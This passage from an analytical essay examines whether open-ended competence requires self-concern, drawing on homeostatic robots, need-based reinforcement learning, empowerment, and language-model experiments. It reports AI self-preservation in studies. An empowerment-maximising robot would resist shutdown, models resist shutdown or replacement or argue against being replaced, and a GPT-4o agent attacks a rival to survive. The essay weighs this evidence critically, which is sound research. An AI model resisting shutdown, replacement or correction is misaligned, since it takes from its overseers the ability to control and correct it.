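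A robot whose need and task merely do not interfere is close to what the added-goal reply describes. It maintains itself and also does something else. Before the swap, nobody could have distinguished it from the robots that would recover, but its need did not help it when the task went wrong. Similarly, if self-concern, S, is merely added to another goal, G, it may help a mind recognize what matters for survival without helping it understand theorems.

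A defender of the reply can answer that these robots had a stake but lacked the goal of approaching lights, which existed only in Di Paolo's scoring program. Only neural activity could trigger learning in the robots. A rule that changed the connections whenever a robot got farther from a light might have helped the ones that failed, without any reference to their needs. This answer seems right, but it gives up part of the care argument, because if G needs its own way of detecting failure, S is not what makes the mind competent at pursuing G.

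The robots that recovered suggest another possibility, that a goal might be tied to self-maintenance without serving it in any obvious way. Their need and their task depended on each other, but the link was arbitrary, since Di Paolo could presumably have scored robots for avoiding lights instead. The link is also weak, because the neural connections stop changing as soon as the neurons are back in range. If driving in circles in the dark had happened to bring the neurons back into range, the robot would have kept doing that. Its need protected the task only as long as nothing else met the need, so a change of circumstances could change its behavior.

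In a second simulation, Di Paolo gave the robot a battery that recharged in light. The robot's environment, as well as its neurons, now linked its need for energy to its task of approaching lights, because a robot that stayed away from lights would run down. This link is more dependable, but it makes approaching lights a way of feeding, much as a theorem-prover might work only to pay for its electricity.

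#### Two ways of staying in range

Hiroyuki Iizuka and Di Paolo came closer to producing a goal that the need permits but does not dictate. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics* (2007), they gave a simulated robot two separate regions of neural activity in which its connections would stay fixed. Artificial evolution linked one region to approaching one kind of light and the other region to approaching another kind. The evolved robot pursued one kind for a long time and then sometimes switched to the other. Each behaviour lasted because the connections stayed fixed within its region, and the switches came from the interaction between the robot's neurons and what it encountered. Iizuka and Di Paolo call this a minimal model of preference.

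Either light could keep the robot stable, so stability did not determine which one it pursued. This fits Di Paolo's view that habits can be partly independent of survival, and it gives the added-goal reply a small working example. However, the robot had only two lights to choose from, and evolution had already connected both to its stability. The robot would not have pursued a third activity that lacked this connection.

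In their 2008 paper, *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation*, they tried to improve the link between internal stability and behaviour, which was the weak point of the original simulation. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, object to this whole line of work. They say that its designers programmed the robots to keep certain arbitrary values within a set range and labelled those values "homeostatic". Having neurons outside the range did not make a robot less able to function. At worst, the scoring program removed the robot from the population, which the robot had no way of detecting.

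### When to stop working

In the 1960s, the psychologist Masanao Toda proposed a thought experiment about a robot that has to interrupt its work to refuel. The robot, called the "Fungus Eater," collects uranium ore on a distant planet and runs on a fungus that grows there. Searching for fungus leaves it less time to search for ore. Toda assigned value to the ore itself, and to the fungus only because it lets the robot collect more ore. The Fungus Eater therefore has instrumental self-preservation but no self-concern.

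McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, studied robots that alternate between working, finding fuel and refuelling. The simplest rule would have such a robot stop work at a fixed threshold, such as 20% of a full battery. McFarland and Spier's robots instead multiply each resource's deficit (how much of it the robot lacks) by its cue (how strongly the surroundings indicate that it is available), and pursue the resource with the larger product.

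Suppose we treat unfinished work as a deficit too. A robot has an energy deficit of 0.4 and a work deficit of 0.3. The cue for work is 0.5, but the cue for energy is only 0.2 because the charger is far away. Multiplying deficit by cue gives 0.15 for work and 0.08 for energy, so the robot works. If it then passes a charger and the energy cue rises to 0.9, the product for energy becomes 0.36 and the robot stops to refuel, although its battery is hardly emptier than before. Neither the need nor the task has a fixed priority. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, criticise the rule for being based only on the present. It ignores what the robot loses by switching activities, and it is hard to see how it could handle work that loses value with delay.

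Wawerla and Vaughan work out what a robot should do if only work has value and that value falls over time. Their robot travels between a work site and a refuelling site. They prove that it should stop working only when it has just enough energy left to reach the refuelling site, or when its battery is empty and it can never work again. Stopping any earlier postpones work for no benefit, and stopping between the two leaves it stranded on the way to refuel.

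Whether the robot should return to refuel or keep working until its energy runs out depends on how quickly the work loses value. Suppose that each session at the work site lasts an hour, that the energy for the trip back could instead power ten more minutes of work, and that the robot needs an hour to travel, refuel and return. If work loses half its value every hour, the extra ten minutes are worth about 4.7 minutes of work at the start of the first session, and all later sessions together are worth about 14.4, so the robot should refuel. If work loses half its value every twenty minutes, as it might when people are trapped in a collapsed building, the figures are about 1.1 and 0.4, and the robot should keep working until its energy runs out.

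Wawerla and Vaughan call indifference to the robot's lifespan a key difference between the purposes of robots and animals. This difference can be very small in practice. In the rescue case, a robot that also valued its own continued existence at one minute of work would return to the charger, because the two options differ by only about two-thirds of a minute. In the slower case, the robot returns even without self-concern. An observer could therefore watch a robot refuel on schedule for years without learning whether it valued its own survival.

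### Needs as a source of reward

Most learning machines of this kind now use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that bring the most reward over time. The designer usually decides what counts as a reward, but in 2011 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed deriving it from the agent's needs. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) review the resulting work in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* and call the approach homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning.

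The agent has a set point for each internal quantity, such as energy or water. Its drive is the distance between its present state and the set points. Keramati and Gutkin allow several ways of measuring this distance, the most familiar being the straight-line one:

d = √[(energy set point − energy)² + (water set point − water)²].

The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Suppose an agent is three units short of energy and four short of water, so its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A meal that restores all three units of energy leaves a drive of 4, for a reward of 1. If the agent had not been thirsty, the same meal would have reduced its drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. A meal that took the agent far above its energy set point would give a negative reward.

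An agent that maximises this reward, with later rewards counting for less, also minimises its deviations from the set points, discounted in the same way. It can act before a deviation occurs. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a bell regularly came before a spell of cold, and the agent learned to shiver at the bell. This raised its temperature slightly in advance, a small deviation that it accepted to avoid a larger one. A fever similarly disturbs the body's temperature but helps to end an infection.

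Under this measure of distance, one strong need reduces the reward for meeting another. Yoshida and colleagues report that animals show this kind of competition. The effect matters for mixed goals if a designer treats a task as one more need. If the theorem-prover is four theorems short of its set point and its energy is at the set point, the next theorem brings a reward of 1. If it is also 30 units short of energy, the same theorem lowers its drive only from about 30.27 to 30.15, a reward of about 0.12. Hunger therefore makes energy more urgent and removes most of the reward for proving theorems. That reward returns after a meal, so the need for energy dominates only temporarily and leaves the content of G unchanged. A drive that added the squares of the deficits would not have this effect, because the reward for meeting each need would not depend on the state of the others.

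Yoshida and colleagues describe work by Zack Dulberg and others in which each of an agent's needs has its own sub-agent. Each sub-agent learns separately how to meet its need, and they compete over what the whole agent does next. This arrangement resembles the committees that Armstrong and Wentworth describe. In complex and changing environments, it did better than a single learner responsible for every need.

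In the mathematics of homeostatic learning, a need is no different from any other target. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that people set themselves financial goals, which then work as set points for money, even though missing a savings target isn't fatal. If money can have a set point, so can theorems or grains of sand, and homeostatic learning therefore places no limit on final goals. If anything makes energy a need, it is what happens to the agent when its energy runs out, and the drive function does not specify that.

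### Helping another agent to eat

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used homeostatic learning to study when one agent will feed another. Their simplest world imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner has none. Each has an energy state that is either high or low, and a high state has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The possessor can eat, which makes its own state high, or pass food, which makes its partner's state high. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

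Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor, which differed in whether they could observe the partner's state and whether that state affected their own drive. When it did, the possessor's drive was

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner).

| Condition | Observes partner's need | Partner's need adds to its drive | Learned to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
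| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Yes, often feeding the partner when it had no need |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly when the partner was low |

An agent that had food and only observed its partner's hunger treated that hunger as just another fact. Yoshida and Man explain that self-concern could not lead it to share because eating was always better for its own energy, since passing the food instead risked leaving it low.

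The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds. In the first, an agent had to carry food along a row of five squares to a trapped partner. In the second, both agents moved freely on a plane, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. After training with affective empathy, an agent would fetch food and bring it to its stranded partner.

In another experiment, the possessor could not read its partner's energy directly. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its internal state, and the possessor learned to interpret expressions by comparing its own expressions with its own internal state. After this training, pairs in the row of squares lasted an average of about 350 steps with cognitive empathy, about 2,150 with affective empathy, and between 2,600 and 2,800 with full empathy. A partner that started at its set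 point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so possessors with only cognitive empathy apparently gave away almost no food.

#### Whether the help serves the helper

Yoshida and Man describe their result as one agent's distress affecting another's well-being. On that description, the possessor helps out of self-concern, to relieve its own drive. Their formula also fits another description, because it is a weighted sum that gives two-thirds of the weight to the possessor's own energy and one-third to its partner's. The partner's hunger is a separate term that a designer added and could remove. It does not drain the possessor's battery or shorten its life in any way that the drive measures.

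The second description seems better, because self-concern could have produced helping but did not. In the simplest world, the run ended for both agents if one starved, and on the plane, each agent might later need the other to rescue it. An agent that valued persisting would therefore have had an instrumental reason to keep its partner alive. The agents with no coupling did not learn to do so, probably because their reward depended on changes in drive. By that measure, a possessor that is well fed when the run ends has lost nothing. Its goal is closer to being comfortable than to persisting, so it is an imperfect model of S.

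One could ask whether a coupled agent wants its partner to eat or wants its own drive to fall, as Batson asked about his participants. Direct coupling can't separate the two, since only feeding the partner lowers the term. Expressions can, because the possessor's drive then depends on what it infers from its partner's display. The possessor could lower its drive by covering its partner's face, or painting a contented one over it, while the partner starved. Yoshida and Man did not give it these options. An agent that used them would be like Spivak's computer that plays heartbeat sounds beside a dying patient.

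Food is also too easy to get in the simplest world for the experiment to reveal much about conflict. Suppose the possessor passes food whenever its partner is low and it is not low itself, and eats at all other times. If we ignore the rule that ends a run, the partner is then low about 9% of the time and the possessor about 0.9%. If the possessor never passes food, the partner ends up low all the time and the possessor never is. Sharing therefore gives a lower average drive than never sharing for any weight on the partner above 0.01. Yoshida and Man use a weight of 0.5, fifty times that threshold. The experiment does not show what an agent would do if it could save its partner only at serious risk to itself, because food never runs out and a possessor that goes hungry by sharing can eat at the next step.

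### A network that can spoil its own learning

Man and colleagues tested whether having something at stake makes a learner more competent. They used a neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits, and wanted its mistakes to impair its own functioning.

Man and colleagues let the network alter its own learning rate, which determines how much the network changes after each example. If the rate is too low, the network cannot keep up with a changing world, and if it is too high, the network changes too much after each example. After every hundred images, the network could "ingest" or reject the current digit. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raised it. The network tested two versions of itself on the images it had just seen, one with the changed rate and one with the present rate, and ingested the digit only if the changed version was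 more accurate.

To change the network's environment, Man and colleagues picked two digits and swapped their labels, so that, for example, every image of a zero was labeled "nine" and every nine "zero". They compared the network with needs to one whose learning rate was fixed and another whose rate varied randomly. Without swaps, the fixed-rate network was the most accurate, and the network with needs was only marginally worse up to about ten swaps in each pass through the data. With 500 swaps per pass, or one for every hundred or so images, the fixed-rate network fell almost to chance while the network with needs kept improving. When periods of frequent swaps alternated with calmer ones, the network with needs raised its learning rate quickly when swaps became frequent and lowered it slowly afterwards.

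Man and colleagues conclude that vulnerability can help a learner adapt. They acknowledge that they used only two sets of simple images, showed the network the same images repeatedly, and did not compare it with standard methods for adjusting learning rates. A more basic doubt is whether vulnerability caused the benefit, because the network with needs could adjust its learning rate to the conditions and test each adjustment before making it, which neither of the other networks could do. A further comparison could use a network that tests higher and lower rates in the same way but can choose either at any time, without waiting for a suitable digit. If that network did as well or better, the benefit would come from the testing.

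In Man and colleagues' pseudocode, the network is also safer than their description suggests. The digit it predicts, rather than the actual digit, determines whether the learning rate rises or falls. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7, the rate rises, as it did in the test. To adapt the comparison that Man and colleagues use, it is as if beer mistaken for coffee became coffee. A mistaken label can therefore deprive the network of a useful change, but cannot produce the opposite of the change it chose.

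The network accepts a change to its learning rate if and only if the change improves its classification. Its supposed need is therefore a means to the task rather than a second final goal, which makes it a very small-scale form of instrumental self-preservation. The experiment suggests that a system copes better with change when it monitors its own ability to learn, but does not support the stronger claim that the system has to care about itself for its own sake.

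### Empowerment as a general kind of self-concern

A learning rate or a battery is a very particular thing to need. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose a measure that applies to any agent with sensors and a way of acting. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues introduced in 2005, is how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. Its formal definition is

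E(s) = max I(S′; A),

where s is the present situation, A is the agent's action and S′ is what it senses afterwards. I(S′; A) is the mutual information between them, or how much the later sensor reading reveals about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could distribute its choices among its actions.

If a robot can move in four directions, and each always leads to a different sensor reading, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a wall makes two of the directions lead to the same reading, the robot can produce only three different readings, and its empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits. If the robot is locked in a box where its actions don't change the reading, its empowerment is zero. Empowerment also falls if the results are too random for the robot to tell what it has caused.

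Guckelsberger and Salge propose empowerment to meet Froese and Ziemke's demand for a value that nobody imposes from outside. The measure does not refer to any task or particular kind of sensor, and an agent can calculate it from its own interactions with its surroundings. They treat zero empowerment as a form of death, because an agent that can no longer influence anything it senses cannot restore its own abilities. Switching off a robot removes all its empowerment, even if its battery is full. They note that a robot that maintains its empowerment would therefore try to stop people from shutting it down.

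Empowerment can also distinguish degrees of danger. On a narrow bridge in a high wind, a robot near the edge is more likely to be blown off and lose all its options than one in the middle. A robot that maximises empowerment can therefore prefer the middle without having been damaged or told about bridges. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Daniel Polani, agents that maximised empowerment kept themselves running even when energy was scarce.

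Empowerment is an attractive candidate for S because a designer could combine it with almost any G. How much room it would leave for G depends on whether the agent maximises empowerment or only keeps it above zero. Suppose our theorem-prover can distinguish 16 results of its actions when it uses only its own computer, and 1,024 if it takes over the building's controls. Taking over would raise its empowerment from 4 bits to 10. If it only has to keep empowerment above zero, it can ignore the building and work on mathematics. If it maximises empowerment, more control always scores higher on S, and S will dominate G if given enough weight. The difference is considerable for a mixed goal, although Guckelsberger and Salge regard staying above zero as a special case of maximising.

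Empowerment is also not quite the same as survival. A robot may need a mechanic to switch it off for ten minutes to replace a failing part. Its empowerment would be zero during the repair, so a robot that never let its empowerment reach zero would refuse and break down permanently. A person who agrees to a general anaesthetic for life-saving surgery accepts a similar interval. With a longer horizon, the robot could predict that it would regain its options, but it would still depend on other people to switch it back on, and Guckelsberger and Salge define death as the inability to recover without such help.

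They concede that maximising empowerment does not make an agent precarious. The agent must already depend on its surroundings, either by design or through self-organisation. If it does, they argue, what empowerment marks as relevant is of genuine concern to the agent. An enactivist could accept everything they say about behaviour and still ask why calculating this quantity, rather than some other, turns dependence into concern, since many ordinary programs also depend on their surroundings and calculate something about them.

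### Choices made in advance

In all these worlds, the designers decided beforehand what could be relevant. Yoshida and Man's possessor never has to discover, among countless other facts, that its partner's energy matters, because the simulation supplies the energy or an expression that depends on it. The success or failure of an agent with two actions cannot show whether such discoveries depend on self-concern. The sensor swap comes closest to testing this, since evolution had not prepared the robots for it, but the lights were still the only relevant things in their world.

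Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 is also fixed during training. The possessor can learn to change its behaviour but not how much its partner counts, so a million steps of training cannot show whether self-concern would gradually displace concern for the partner. A researcher could test this by putting the weight inside the network, where learning can alter it. They could then make food scarce for a long time, make it plentiful again, and see whether the weight returns to its old value. Iizuka and Di Paolo's robot could change its preference in this open-ended way, but it had no survival needs that could compete with that preference.

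An agent with hunger and an arbitrary task would be easy to build. If the number of grains of sand still uncounted replaced the partner's drive in Yoshida and Man's formula, the agent would probably learn to eat and count. Bostrom would take this as an illustration of his thesis. A care theorist would answer that the designer imposed the hunger as much as the counting, and that starvation in a simulation only makes the program start another run. More agents of the same design would not settle this disagreement. The care theorist would have much stronger evidence if an agent that had to keep itself running outside a simulation coped with unforeseen faults better than an equally capable machine that did not have to maintain itself.

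## Evidence from language models

Large language models handle a huge range of requests that nobody listed in advance, and their designers gave them no needs such as hunger or a battery to keep charged. If they have open-ended competence without self-concern, the care argument fails and the added-goal reply is unnecessary. If they have acquired some self-concern anyway, their behaviour might show how it combines with the tasks people give them.

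### Relevance without a drive to survive

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts much of what Jonas and Jaeger claim about organisms. He adds that evolution has given organisms many separate ways of telling what helps from what harms. A dislike of bitter tastes, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Values like this also direct attention, so an animal that looks out for food and predators can ignore most of what is in front of it.

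He argues that an intelligence with no such values would face the relevance problem in its worst form. A chess game with about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns can go roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer could score them all with a utility function and pick the best.

Language models avoid this search because they have learned from billions of human documents how a text is likely to continue. As they produce each word, they give more weight to the earlier words that are relevant to it. People wrote those documents with their own concerns in mind, so in Heylighen's view a model that learns to continue them simultaneously learns what people find relevant and what they find acceptable.

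Yet he finds no drive for self-maintenance in these models. A model does nothing to secure its electricity supply, because the data centre's staff take care of that, and it would stop if the power failed. Its goals come from its users.

Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they cannot separate knowledge from values. His objection differs from the care theorist's, which holds that a capable mind must want to persist. Heylighen thinks a capable model has absorbed something like human values and has no wish to persist. If he is right, the care argument's second premise is false, because a model can solve the relevance problem even though nothing matters to the model itself.

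Heylighen's case against orthogonality is less convincing than his account of relevance. An agent can have a single goal even if there are far too many possibilities to search exhaustively. A chess program aims only at winning, and it needs to examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games because it can judge which positions are promising. Heylighen could answer that chess is too narrow for the comparison, but an agent can also know what is relevant to a goal it does not share, as a detective knows what matters to a burglar. A model that had read enough could presumably work out what matters for counting sand. Heylighen also says that models need guardrails against requests from terrorists and criminals, which would be unnecessary if their knowledge were useful only for good ends. He gives a reason to expect models trained on human text to start with roughly human values, but the orthogonality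 thesis covers all possible minds.

### Whether borrowed relevance is enough

A care theorist can answer that the models' ability to pick out what is relevant comes from human writing. People noticed what they did because they could go hungry, be embarrassed or die, and the models reproduce the patterns in what they wrote. A model might choose the right German word for "sheepish" in Haugeland's story of the rat because so many embarrassed people have written about how embarrassment feels. Relevance would then still depend on self-concern, but on the writers' rather than the model's.

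This may be true as history, but a care theorist who says it gives up the care argument's conclusion that any agent with open-ended competence has self-concern itself. If a machine can inherit the results of other beings' concern, it does not need its own. To save the conclusion, the theorist has to add that inherited relevance is limited, so that models fail in situations unlike any that people have written about.

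ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes close to testing this. It places a system in small interactive environments without instructions, so the system has to act to find out what its actions do and what counts as success. The better language models do on it, the less plausible it is that borrowed relevance runs out.

The care theorist can still point out that people designed these environments for people to solve, so the features that matter are the kinds people tend to notice. The designers also fixed the possible actions in advance, which makes each environment a small world in Jaeger's sense. Heylighen classes mathematics as a closed world too, although AI systems have recently proved and disproved conjectures in it.

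A harder test would use a setting where human experience is misleading and nobody has chosen the possible actions. But if care theorists call a task closed whenever a machine succeeds at it, "open-ended" will mean whatever machines cannot yet do. Language models already handle such a wide range of requests that the second premise is doubtful, though not quite refuted.

### Treasure beyond the poison

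Even if competence does not require self-concern, language models could have some. If models learn human values from human text, they could also learn the value people place on staying alive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, think that models have done so, because people's writing about decisions is full of reasoning about survival.

Eight language models controlled agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and it gained 50 from a food source. An agent that ran out of energy died. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

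In one experiment, the prompt also gave the agent the task of going north and collecting treasure within 20 steps. In one version, the route was safe. In the other, the agent had to cross a poison area, and the prompt warned that it would "die soon" if it stepped there. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Safe path | Path through poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
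| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33% |

Average compliance fell from 94% to 65%, so the danger clearly affected the models' behavior, but they still complied more often than not. Masumori and Ikegami note that larger models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always complied. If competence depended on self-concern, one might have expected larger models to comply less often. The differences between models are uncertain, however, because each model's percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per figure. A model with a true compliance rate of 50% would have about a one in three chance of complying in two or fewer of six runs.

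Refusing to cross the poison also does not necessarily mean putting survival before the task. The three models that always complied averaged 6.7 units of progress north through the poison, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path to the same treasure. "Compliance" may therefore have meant entering the poison rather than reaching the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure had no reason to set out if it expected to die on the way. A model trained to be helpful might also take the warning as a hint not to cross, since people who say a step is fatal usually don't want the listener to take it.

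The models may also have been playing a character. In a second experiment, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of runs, but in only 17% when the prompt added "You are a player in a simulation game". Masumori and Ikegami take the difference as a sign that the original aggression may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the agent had as much to lose under either prompt, so the result fits at least as well with a model that continues a survival story in one way and a story about a game in another. The added sentence made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of the runs with either prompt.

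### Giving way to a group

Newer studies put an agent's survival in conflict with the good of a group. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), agents running on five small models used energy for every piece of text they generated and gained energy by answering exam questions. An agent whose energy reached zero stopped until another agent donated some.

The prompt gave all the agents survival as their primary motivation, along with the goal of maximising energy, either their own or the whole group's. This is close to a mixed goal written in words, with the same S in both conditions but a different G. The agents' behaviour depended on G. When the goal was the group's energy, agents donated to revive others, sometimes at the cost of stopping themselves. S therefore did not dominate, even though the prompt made it primary. But stopping was less final than death, because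 another donation could reverse it. An agent might also have expected a revived partner to earn energy and donate in return.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes five agents that shared a fishery. Each needed seven units of fish per round, and removal was permanent. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell until it could sustain a catch of 28 units, enough for four agents. The agents could write rules as short programs and vote on them, including rules that expelled a member.

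Agents readily proposed such rules but seldom passed them. In seven of the eight models Rehm tested, agents were less likely to vote for their own proposals if a preview showed that the rule would expel them rather than a peer. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, approved 85% of its proposals when the preview named a peer and 3% when it named the agent itself.

This apparently strong self-concern was easy to change. Rehm varied a short note in the prompt while keeping the situation and the law, which expelled a named agent, the same. Depending on the note, the models approved their own removal between 2.5% and 91% of the time. Notes about the community increased their willingness to remove themselves much more than their willingness to remove others. The wording mattered mainly when fish were scarce. With plenty of fish, approval of self-removal differed by no more than nine percentage points across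 the five notes Rehm compared, so the models were not simply obeying whatever the note suggested.

### Two needs at once

A mixed goal also has to last through a long series of decisions. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest task, a model had to keep one level near a target for 100 steps by choosing how much to consume, while random changes pushed the level up or down. Each unit consumed earned one point, but if the level was more than ten units from its target, the model lost ten points per unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded.

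The models did worse with two independent levels. Often a model kept both near their targets for a while and then drove one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini increased its consumption step by step until one level was almost 11,000 units above its target, while the other stayed close to its own. At step 99 it consumed 325 units, which earned 325 points and left it with a penalty of nearly 110,000.

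In a further task, the model could increase two totals without limit, but each addition to a total was worth less than the one before. The best policy was to keep the totals roughly equal. Both models tended to put everything into one. A hint in the prompt about balance helped but did not prevent this.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples of failures rather than failure rates, and some runs went well throughout. They offer several hypotheses about the causes. A model may copy its own recent actions instead of responding to the current state. It may fall back on the assumption that more is better. Or its training may have added up different goals with fixed weights, so that fully pursuing one goal while neglecting another was often good enough. The copying resembles habit as Di Paolo describes it.

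One of the two goals did come to dominate, but it wasn't self-concern, because both levels were just numbers in a prompt and nothing happened to the model when one left its range. The study therefore gives no reason to expect survival in particular to dominate. It does suggest that if a designer merely told such a model to look after itself and prove theorems, either goal might eventually take over. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may balance two goals better.

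### A final goal, a means or a role

In several experiments, language models have sometimes resisted being shut down, and researchers disagree about why. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes this behaviour to the pursuit of other goals rather than to a survival instinct. Masumori and Ikegami are more willing to speak of an instinct.

Watching an agent protect itself may not settle the matter. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, defines two types of agent by what they maximise:

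- Type A maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ · aliveₜ.
- Type B maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ · rₜ.

Here aliveₜ is 1 if the agent still exists at step t and 0 otherwise, rₜ is the reward it receives at that step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Type A wants to exist as an end in itself, while Type B tries to survive only because survival brings reward.

Suppose a Type B theorem-prover proves one theorem, worth 1, at every step while it exists, and gets nothing after it is destroyed. Then rₜ equals aliveₜ, and the two sums are the same whatever the agent does. The two types therefore rank every plan the same way, and no amount of observation could tell them apart. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to break the link between survival and reward, for example by offering to replace the agent with a successor that would do the work better.

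In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model faced each decision twice, once as the existing system and once as its replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the existing system when it was in that role and installing the replacement when it was in the other.

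Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their recommendation in this way in more than 40% of cases. When cast as the existing system, they often cited switching costs that they dismissed when cast as the replacement. The tendency did not track general ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83% on a test of difficult science questions and reversed its recommendation in 3.5% of cases, while GPT-5.2 scored 90% and did so in 61%.

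A model that cared only about having the best system should give the same answer in both roles, so these reversals are hard to explain as self-preservation instrumental to that goal. They are not clear evidence of self-concern either. The same network recommended getting rid of the old system as soon as the prompt gave it the other role, so it was defending its assigned role rather than the program that was actually running. A model can argue for whichever role it is given without wanting either system to be chosen.

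Migliarini and colleagues also told one model, Qwen3-30B, that the replacement was the existing system with some further training (a fine-tuned version). The rate of reversals fell from 77% to 68%, and from 33% to 17% in a variant that reasons at length before answering. They conclude that models resist a break in identity. The drop would fit a self that can continue in a modified successor, but a fine-tuned version should also be easier to install, so there is good reason to worry less about switching costs.

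A low rate of reversals is also ambiguous. When Migliarini and colleagues used real model names and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with lower scores. It may have been deferring to the rival instead of weighing the evidence.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025, two of which bear on self-preservation. They rate the case for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supports it but has serious limitations. Both studies put models in an obvious crisis and emphasized a particular goal, so the models may have been playing a role, following instructions or solving the problem in front of them. Uuk and colleagues also note that neither study looked for less obvious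 kinds of self-preservation, such as concealing abilities or gathering resources long before any threat appears.

The influence of wording also makes it harder to infer a mixed goal from a model's behaviour. In the formula (1 − w)·G + w·S, the weight w is a property of the agent. A fixed weight could explain why Rehm's models approved their own removal 2.5% of the time with one note and 91% with another, but only if the notes changed G or what the models believed about their situation. Otherwise, the weight itself depends on the prompt. In that case, we can say whether self-concern dominates in a language model only for a particular prompt.
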